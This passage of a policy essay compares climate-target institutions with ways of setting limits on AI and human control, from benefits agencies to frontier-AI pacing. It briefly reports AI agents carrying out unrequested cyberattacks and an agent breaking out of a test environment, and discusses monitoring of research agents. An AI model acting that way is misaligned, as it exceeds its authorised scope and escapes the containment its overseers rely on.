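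It can also be hard to tell which direction is tighter. Suppose the benefits office has 500 hours a year for reviews. It can spend half an hour on each of 1,000 refusals or ten minutes on each of 3,000. A rule that lets the percentage of refusals reviewed go up easily but not down would favour the second option, even if reviewers with only ten minutes per case approve nearly everything. The one-way rule should therefore protect the time per case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, as well as the number of cases they see.

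## Can the routes share the work?

Climate policy is probably the best place to look for an answer, because expert committees, parliaments and citizens' assemblies have all worked on numerical targets for greenhouse gas emissions. The comparison is limited because scientists can measure emissions in tonnes, while human control has no agreed unit. But like a target for human control, a climate target combines technical knowledge with a judgement about how much cost and risk people should accept, and some governments have split those jobs between different bodies.

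### The UK Climate Change Act

In its original form, the *Climate Change Act 2008* required ministers to ensure that the UK's net emissions in 2050 would be at least 80% below the 1990 level. Today's ministers have to do very little to make a promise about 2050, so the Act also requires carbon budgets, which cap emissions over five-year periods. The government sets each budget about 12 years before it starts.

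An independent expert body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each carbon budget and must publish its advice. Ministers can choose a different level if they explain why. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the budget, according to ECIU's *Analysis*, a briefing from a UK climate think tank. The committee also reports on progress every year, and the government must respond to Parliament.

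In February 2025, the Climate Change Committee published its advice on the seventh carbon budget, which covers 2038 to 2042. In June 2026 the government accepted the recommended cap of 535 million tonnes, about 87% below 1990 levels, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*. The House of Commons approved the cap by 332 votes to 94, as Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?* records. In the committee's *Response to the Government's Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026), its chair welcomed the decision and said that the government, which decides how to meet the cap, "must make its own pathway".

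David Cameron, who led the Conservative opposition when Parliament was preparing the Act, wanted independent experts to set the targets themselves. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean* explains that Parliament left that power with the government. In practice this has made less difference than one might expect, because no government has gone against the committee's advice when setting a budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the seventh budget. The sixth budget didn't even get a full debate in the Commons.

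A minister can also change the 2050 percentage without a new Act if both Houses agree. Under *The target for 2050*, the opening part of the current law, the minister generally needs to show significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050, according to LSE, and by the end of June the target had risen from 80% to 100%. The UK Government's *Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* gives new scientific knowledge as the reason.

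The science had changed, but whether the UK should aim for 100% rather than 95% also depended on how much warming people were prepared to risk and how much of the effort a rich country should take on. So the Act lets ministers present a choice based partly on values as a response to evidence. The restriction is still useful, since a minister can't lower the target by order just because it has become expensive. A law on human control could similarly allow a target to be lowered because of new evidence about errors or reviewers, but not because of a shortage of reviewers.

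### What the committee changed, and who wants to abolish it

*The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, 2018) concluded that the UK's Committee on Climate Change had made a material difference to the legal targets, to debates in Parliament and to new laws on energy, infrastructure, housing and water. People on all sides used and trusted its analysis, and opposition politicians used it particularly often. CCCEP's summary of the research, *How influential is the UK's Committee on Climate Change?*, adds that Conservatives cited the committee least, perhaps because they had been in government for most of the previous decade and could rely on official data.

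Politicians without a civil service therefore had figures that they could use to check what ministers told them. Snohomish's assembly had no such source.

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. It is hard to say how much the Act contributed, since emissions also depend on the economy and the price of technology. CCCEP warned that funding cuts and delays in approving new members could weaken the committee. Ministers can weaken it in these ways without changing the target, and few voters would notice.

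The Act now faces a more direct threat. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it if her party wins a majority at the next election, which is due by August 2029. Bob Ward of LSE, a critic of the plan, complained that she offered no analysis to support it. The Conservative Party's *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) promises to abolish the "unaccountable" committee and "restore power to elected politicians". *'A decisive moment'* (Holder, 2026) reports that the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed the seventh budget. A Conservative MP also put a motion to repeal the Act on the Commons agenda for 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*).

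Elected politicians formally already have the power that the Conservatives want to restore to them. They can reject a budget, and 94 MPs tried to. But if ministers always accept the committee's number, and MPs sometimes approve it without a full debate, voters could reasonably feel that the experts are deciding. A government that wanted to keep such a system might benefit from occasionally disagreeing with its experts, or at least showing that it had considered doing so.

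The Smith School, an environmental research centre at Oxford, describes a framework that stayed stable for years while individual policies changed. That stability depended on the main parties agreeing that there should be a target. A framework for human control would depend on the same agreement, because a legislature can make a target awkward for ministers to change but can't stop a later majority from repealing the whole law.

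### Assemblies that received a target

The French government convened its climate convention after the yellow vest protests, which a planned rise in the carbon tax had fuelled (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). The government had already set the target, a cut in emissions of at least 40% by 2030. It asked the members for measures "in a spirit of social justice", according to the CESE, the official council that ran the convention (translated from French). Asking citizens about the measures made sense because France's difficulty was finding ones that people would accept.

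The members produced 149 proposals. President Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 "without a filter", according to Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site. Counts of how many the government then carried out differ. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that it had implemented 20% of the proposals (about 30) and another 51% (about 76) in modified form, which leaves about 43. By the earlier count that Germann and colleagues cited, the government had rejected more than half.

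Some of this gap may be due to the passage of time, but people also disagree about how much a proposal can change before it becomes a different one. In late 2020 the government listed 51 measures as partly or completely implemented. A network of campaign groups said about 30 of these fell well short of what the members had asked for, according to CDURABLE.info's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020). For example, members wanted a carbon score on all consumer products and services, which the government's bill made part of a broader environmental label. Two of the convention's advisers, Martin and Geoffron, placed the proposal under "implementation" in their table, *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021), but somebody who wanted shoppers to see a simple carbon number might say the bill changed it.

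Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. The preference for incentives is a problem for anyone who wants an assembly to propose human-control targets, because requiring a person to make a decision is regulation. The finding about detail suggests that "a caseworker must decide every refusal of disability benefit" would get a better response than "humans should always make the final decisions", though ministers might also find the detailed version easier to reject.

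Six House of Commons committees set up Climate Assembly UK to work out how the country could reach net zero by 2050, a date Parliament had already chosen. Members still voted on two proposals to get there sooner, and slightly more members opposed them than supported them, according to AOL's *Recommendations from UK's first national citizens assembly on climate change* (2020). So people who are given a target may still want to discuss it.

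Boswell, Dean and Smith (2022), in *Can citizen deliberation address the climate crisis?*, argue that organisers should pay more attention to how climate assemblies fit into ordinary politics. Giving an assembly an official target is one way to do that, because ministers have already committed to the goal, but then citizens don't get to say whether the goal is right.

### Jersey's choice of a date

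In Jersey, a self-governing island near the French coast, the parliament (the States Assembly) resolved in 2019 to aim for carbon neutrality by 2030. It then explicitly allowed a citizens' assembly to recommend an earlier or later deadline. The citizens' assembly had 45 members, who met online 15 times between March and May 2021.

Members of Jersey's Citizens' Assembly on Climate Change ended by choosing from five target dates for carbon neutrality. According to the assembly's *Achieving Carbon Neutrality* (2021), 23 of the 43 members who voted put 2030 first, 11 chose 2035, six chose 2040, two chose 2045 and one chose 2050. If two of the 2030 voters had preferred 2035, no date would have had a majority. The members also knew that politicians had already picked 2030, so the vote is better evidence that an assembly can confirm a proposed target than that it can come up with one itself.

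They had more trouble when facilitators then asked how large Jersey's own cut in emissions should be by 2030. Being carbon neutral means balancing emissions with offsets, which are payments for cutting or absorbing emissions elsewhere, so a carbon-neutral island could cut its emissions by 80% and offset the other 20%, or cut them by 20% and offset 80%. Many members wanted to state an ambition of 95–100%, while many of those who thought this unrealistic suggested 65–80%. The organisers didn't ask them to vote. Many members said that dates and percentages can feel artificial and that they would rather focus on specific aims or decisions.

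In July 2021 the environment minister told the States Assembly that the recommended date was in line with the Assembly's own (Government of Jersey's *Carbon Neutral Jersey*). By November, ministers wanted net zero by 2050, with a 68% cut in emissions by 2030. The Government of Jersey's *Carbon Neutral Roadmap* (2021) argues that net zero is stronger than carbon neutrality because it requires emissions to fall in line with climate science and offsets to remove carbon from the atmosphere. Ministers kept carbon neutrality in 2030 as an option without committing to it. The States Assembly backed the plan by a large majority in April 2022 (ITV News' *Jersey's Carbon Neutral Roadmap given green light by politicians*), and the chief minister has since confirmed the 2050 target (BBC News' *Chief minister reaffirms net zero by 2050 target*).

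It is debatable whether the government overruled the assembly. It moved the main date by 20 years, but its 68% cut is within the range that the more cautious members had called realistic. The main thing it dropped was the commitment to start buying offsets in 2030, and some members had described offsets as a cop-out. A 68% cut would leave about 200,000 tonnes a year, which the government estimated would cost between £2.9 million and £12 million annually to offset.

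The government could also point out that it had accepted 56 of the assembly's recommended actions and rejected only five, with others still under consideration. But this count is a poor guide to how much influence the members had, because it gives a change to the overall target the same weight as a change to a retrofit scheme.

A change of wording like the one from "carbon neutral" to "net zero" could weaken a target for human control. An assembly might recommend that, by 2030, a person make every decision to refuse someone benefits. If officials later defined a "human decision" as one that a person could have stopped, they could claim to meet the target without hiring anyone.

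### A division of labour for AI

A 2026 proposal would give citizens' assemblies two jobs in AI governance. Before anything goes wrong, they would state what society values and how much risk it will accept. After an incident, they would review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly had helped to set.

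Suppose an AI system starts refusing housing benefit to everyone who has recently changed their name. Engineers would look for the fault, because they know the system, the work is urgent, and other people may be able to exploit some of what they find if it is published. Meanwhile, officials would decide whether to switch the system off. If an assembly had already said that nobody should lose their home while officials investigate a suspected fault, the officials would have to suspend evictions. Months later, citizens could examine whether the officials had done so and if they had waited too long.

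This seems a sensible way to combine public values with speed, but the climate cases give it only partial support. France's convention is good evidence that citizens can work out how to pursue a goal fairly, but the government had already set the goal, so the convention doesn't show that citizens can set one. Jersey's assembly came closer to setting one, but its members were uncomfortable with percentages.

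Citizens' review also has a limited precedent. The French convention met again in February 2021 to judge how the government had treated its proposals, and members gave low marks. They had wanted to make "ecocide" a serious crime, but the government made it a lesser offence, and they rated its handling of the proposal 2.7 out of 10. A new group of citizens might be fairer because it would not be judging the treatment of its own work, though it would need time to learn what the first group had meant.

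The more basic objection is that the specialists' part of the work also involves value judgments. Choosing what to measure can change a target as much as choosing its level. Even diagnosing an incident depends on what people count as an incident. If the benefits system makes fewer mistakes overall but more of them affect people who can't read well, an engineer who looks only at the overall error rate may see nothing to investigate.

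British climate policy shows how political the choice of what to measure can be. Engineers can estimate the UK's share of emissions from international flights and shipping, but they can't settle whether the country should be responsible for them and count them in its carbon budgets. In June 2026 the government asked MPs to include these emissions formally from the sixth budget onwards, according to the debate in Westminster Brief's *Climate Change*. The Commons agreed by 329 votes to 94, and voted separately on the size of the seventh budget.

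A similar procedure could answer much of the objection. The specialists would list the reasonable ways to measure human control and show how each would affect the result. If two measures gave nearly the same result, the specialists could choose between them and publish their reasons. If an agency would pass under one measure and fail under another, elected representatives should vote on which to use. The specialists would still have some power because they draw up the list, so citizens and outside researchers should be able to add to it.

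The order of work may need to change too. Members of Jersey's assembly voted on a date first and then found they disagreed about what it should require. An assembly on AI could choose a provisional level, let specialists work out its consequences, and meet again before recommending a final one. That would be slower and more expensive, but members would be less likely to endorse a number before agreeing on what it meant.

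### A minimum level for a benefits agency

A hypothetical national agency decides 50,000 disability benefit claims a year with the help of an AI system. The system refuses 12,000 of them, and 600 of those refusals are wrong. A caseworker takes half an hour to decide a case and corrects 70% of the wrong refusals that reach her. The system marks a quarter of its refusals as doubtful, and these include 60% of the wrong ones.

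The agency needs a minimum level of human decision. A committee of specialists could prepare these options:

| Refusals that a caseworker decides | Hours a year | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200, chosen at random | 600 | 42 | 558 |
| 3,000, marked as doubtful | 1,500 | 252 | 348 |
| 6,000, chosen at random | 3,000 | 210 | 390 |
| All 12,000 | 6,000 | 420 | 180 |

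If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, it makes sense to start with the doubtful cases. Reviewing them corrects more errors than reviewing twice as many random cases, and takes half the time. Each correction takes about six hours of work. Extending the review to all refusals would take about 27 hours for each extra correction, and the agency might prevent more mistakes by using that time in other ways, such as helping people with their forms.

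If the purpose is that nobody should be refused this income unless a person has decided it, only the last row will do. The table can't help anyone choose between these purposes. Someone therefore has to settle the purpose first, and the work could be shared like this:

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who makes it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A citizens' assembly that includes claimants | The legislature | A person must decide before anyone is refused |
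| Level | Specialists cost the options and the assembly recommends one | The minister proposes and the legislature votes | All 12,000 refusals |
| Measure | Specialists | Specialists, with a vote in the legislature on definitions that change the result | The caseworker reads the file before seeing the AI's answer and has half an hour |
| Review trigger | Specialists and the assembly | The legislature writes it into law and an outside auditor applies it | Every three years, or if caseworkers correct fewer than 60% of planted errors |

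As under the Climate Change Act, the minister could propose a different level from the one recommended but would have to explain why. The legislature would have the final say because voters can remove its members and it can fund the caseworkers. The assembly could return after each review to judge whether the agency had served the target's purpose as well as met the number.

The measure is probably the easiest part to undermine. Suppose the agency starts automatically closing claims that have missing documents and records them as "incomplete". If this affects 4,000 of the 12,000 people, caseworkers will still decide 100% of the remaining refusals, and the agency will save 2,000 hours. But those 4,000 people will have no benefit and no human decision. The law would have to cover every outcome that leaves someone without the benefit, whatever the agency calls it.

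The legislature might also vote for the target without providing the money to meet it. In an earlier climate plan, adopted in 2014, Jersey set a path to an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 and committed £1 million a year to pay for it, but then reduced the funding substantially. By 2019 emissions were much closer to the path officials had expected with no plan, though this was partly due to population growth. Similarly, if the benefits agency had only 2,000 hours to review its 12,000 refusals, it could spend ten minutes on each and still report that a person had decided every case.

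Sharing the work can make it harder to know whom to blame. When a claimant loses her home after a wrong refusal, the minister can say he followed the specialists, the specialists can say they only costed the options, and everyone can say the public chose, through an assembly that has since disbanded. Giving the legislature the final vote on the purpose and the level helps, but only if its members debate them. If they approve whatever they are sent, as MPs came close to doing with the sixth carbon budget, specialists will in effect set the target and nobody will have to defend it.

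The agency could also meet its target every year and still be unable to manage without the AI system. Officials would have the power to switch it off in an emergency, but staff with 6,000 hours a year can decide only 12,000 claims, less than a quarter of the total, and the rest would pile up. To avoid that backlog, officials might leave a faulty system running. To make the emergency power usable, the legislature would have to require spare caseworkers as part of the minimum level, and keep paying for them even in years when the system works well and they seem wasteful.

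## Who could set limits for frontier AI across borders?

A legislature can require a caseworker to decide every refusal of disability benefit, and the rule will apply whatever software the agency buys. It has much less power over the software itself. The most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, come from a few companies in the United States and China. If one of these companies releases a model that writes far more persuasive reasons for each refusal, caseworkers in Belgium may stop disagreeing with its recommendations, even though Belgium's parliament had no say in how the company built the model.

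The EU can require companies that want to sell there to follow the AI Act. But the Act mostly does not cover what a company does in its laboratory before it has a product, including using AI to develop the next AI. If a small country restricted such work at home, the work would probably move to another country.

The United States could regulate most of the leading companies, but its president doesn't want them to slow down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. (The polls worded the question differently, and wanting AI to slow down is a long way from choosing a limit.)

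AI companies largely set their own limits. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The news site Axios sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions without political accountability.

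Companies can also make promises that depend on each other. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably do the same. If every company made that promise, they could all keep it without ever slowing down, because each would be waiting for the others. They might also hesitate to agree to slow down together, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their best products can look like a cartel. According to the article, uncertainty about competition law already discourages companies from working together on safety.

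### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt progress.

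His plan has three steps, and different people would make the decisions in each:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators get the kind of access that employees have, and check whether a company keeps to its safety commitments. The company still writes most of those commitments.
- **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
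- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

The term "democratic coordination" could easily mislead a reader. The companies would be in democracies, but nobody would necessarily vote on the limit. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But in the plan, that deliberation has no part in deciding how much extra time there should be.

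Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A pace agreed between companies could protect whichever company is ahead. Amodei himself sees coordination as a way for developers to work on safety without giving up their commercial position or the US lead, which he counts as an advantage. He may still be right about the danger, but his company's commercial interest is a good reason to want somebody else to choose the pace.

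In November, Amodei (2026) gave lawmakers a larger role. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. He adds that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Elected representatives would then choose at least the minimum, which gives the limit a much better claim to legitimacy than a deal between companies.

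But Congress is slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) complains that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act. A legal speed limit would ease that problem, but Congress would have to pass it first.

### OpenAI's proposal and its yardstick

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

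Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits among themselves. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name a body to make that decision. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

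Altman had been more specific about institutions in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that he proposed a US-led international forum of government representatives, technical experts and others. The forum would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed them. Access to the technology would give governments a strong reason to join, though a country that depended on American AI might feel it had little choice about the standards.

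OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or, strictly, piece of a word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave the first correct word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

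OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores in November even though they show competitors where OpenAI stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who preferred it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

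Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. As he describes Pachocki's idea, each company could commit itself to common limits and promise not to cross one until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring what its models do.

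Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Because perplexity is measured before that stage, a company at the limit could make the finished model much more capable without changing its score.

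Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence of how large this gap might be. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies, four years under a fixed cap would still yield roughly two years' worth of progress at the previous pace. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover, so the true figure could well be higher.

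Perplexity is also an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to people. Language models overtook humans at guessing the next word years ago, so the human score doesn't help decide where to set the limit. Someone would have to pick a perplexity and then argue that it corresponds to an acceptable distance above human intelligence.

### A limit on capability and a target for human control

Even a perfect limit on capability would leave most questions about human control open. A county could let a model well below the limit decide every housing application with no human review, while a hospital could allow a model far above the limit only to advise doctors. Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a mediocre system can replace a department if it is cheap enough.

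The two kinds of rule are still connected. People may be unable to oversee a system far more capable than they are, in which case requiring human review would achieve little. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so a judgement about human control would determine when companies may build more capable models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their research AI performs, how they divide up their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Claude models, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

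The 26% figure is a baseline. A target for human control would be something like "people must lead at least half of the research". Amodei's speed limit could become such a target if lawmakers defined it by who leads the work. A target set by Congress would affect people in every country, but Congress answers only to American voters.

### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, want the world's citizens to help set the pace of frontier AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

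Landemore and Tang start by asking why nobody slows down when so many people in the industry want to. They describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and say the second gives companies and officials their main argument against binding rules in the first. They think both are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people see in such races, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, all the hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, which will feed everyone for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only if he expects somebody else to leave first.

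Some invented payoffs for a company with one rival show how this works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Slowing down is a company's best choice if its rival slows down too, and its worst if the rival doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, the company's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two thirds, so more trust that the rival will slow down can change the company's choice even if its goals stay the same.

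A deal to slow down is harder to trust when more companies are involved. If a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping the deal, and one defection ruins it, the deal holds only 59% of the time, so the company should race. If each rival's chance rises to 95%, the deal holds 77% of the time and the company should slow down.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance, not coercion by a world authority. This requires a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness all sides find credible. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do much of the verifying. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' reports can reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment illustrate the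 problem.

A citizens' assembly would have no commercial reason to favour one company, and it could take over choosing the thresholds. But it would still depend on evaluators for the facts, because its members couldn't tell from a briefing whether a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco was secretly training a larger model. If the companies paid those evaluators, much of the conflict of interest would remain.

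The argument also depends on the payoffs. If the 3 in the table were a 5, because being alone in the lead was worth more than a shared slowdown, the company would do better to race no matter what its rival did. Verification would then help only if cheating had consequences, such as losing access to chips. Trump's remark about winning suggests he values the lead that highly. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead authoritarian regimes in AI, although they could stay ahead while both sides slowed down. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is, and a political leader who thinks the danger is small has little reason to value an assembly's assurance.

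### A faster plan in three tiers

A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a wider consultation on what AI is for. She would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global one, but she doubts there is time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she therefore suggests starting with a quicker method and using slower ones to correct it.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant each have about a billion monthly users, so the companies could reach more people than any government. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, with regional versions where people disagreed. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159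 countries in one week, though mainly about how they use AI and what they hope to use it for.

In the second tier, people would discuss the draft together online, with AI facilitators. The third would add local and national citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly could then approve, change or replace the earlier results.

Landemore concedes that the first tier has three problems. The users of a few chatbots may not represent humanity, so the draft would have limited legitimacy. The models that summarise the answers aren't neutral, and an investigation by The Economist found that many express more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed. Outsiders would also struggle to see how the models had turned millions of answers into one text.

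Her main defence is that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. A weakness of that comparison is that the people those constitutions excluded did not also face a document that the most powerful interested party had helped to write. In the first tier, the companies would collect and summarise opinions about limits on themselves.

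ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's assistant also don't officially serve mainland China. Unless Chinese companies took part, the first tier would leave out most people in one of the two countries that matter most. Landemore appeals to those companies to join.

The final document wouldn't be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades even though, as she admits, governments violate it every day. She hopes that those who refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals. That threat might work on a small country, but the United States controls so much of the supply of advanced chips that others could hardly use chips to pressure it.

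### The United Nations and the citizens' track

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Their reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss AI. It met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

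Neither can set a limit on frontier AI. The panel could still matter for Landemore and Tang's argument with their critics, because governments that disagree about the danger might be more willing to believe a panel with members from many countries than a report funded by an American company. But the panel has no inspectors and depends on what companies let it see, and a yearly report is slow when models change every few months.

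The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. It held events in Geneva in July and then published recommendations for the next Dialogue. By September it was running workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies.

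This proposal is more modest than a global assembly that sets the pace, and it could probably begin with less political agreement. If 50 towns each held an assembly, the Dialogue would hear from people whom diplomats rarely meet. But the towns that volunteered wouldn't be a random sample of the world, and governments could still ignore the assemblies.

### Authority, representation and speed

Governments have the clearest authority to impose limits because they can inspect data centres, fine companies and block sales, but each has this authority mainly within its own borders. A treaty between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI, though the rest of the world would have to accept whatever terms the two agreed.

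A global assembly would have the opposite problem. If its 1,000 members mirrored the world's population, about 170 would come from China, 180 from India and 40 from the United States. That is fair to each person, but it would be hard to persuade an American president to accept limits from a body in which Americans held 4% of the seats. Lafont's worry about blind deference also seems to apply more strongly across borders, because people have less reason to assume that a majority of strangers shares their values. Public participation isn't a purely Western idea, though. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) points to traditions that include Indian village assemblies and East African barazas.

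The lottery would need cooperation from governments. The Chinese government could refuse to let organisers contact people, or insist on approving the list, and Chinese members might not feel free to criticise a Chinese company. American members could speak more freely, but the US government would have no obligation to listen to them.

So far, neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in letting an international body set limits. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the scientific panel, with the United States against. China voted in favour and has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be headquartered in Shanghai. The two governments have made some progress directly. In his November essay, Amodei praises White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reporting incidents is much easier than agreeing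 on limits, but it would give each side some practice in checking what the other tells it.

Companies can act fastest. Constantin reports that in September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. The company didn't need a vote or a treaty to pause, and it decided for itself when to resume. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects that it will at times have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious problems before going further, but it also expects to revise its positions as it learns more.

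*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could partly make up for its slowness by setting limits for emergencies in advance. For frontier AI, members might decide that a company must pause if its own staff can no longer explain what most of its research agents are doing. Embedded evaluators could apply that rule within hours if their contracts let them report outside the company and a government was ready to enforce the pause.
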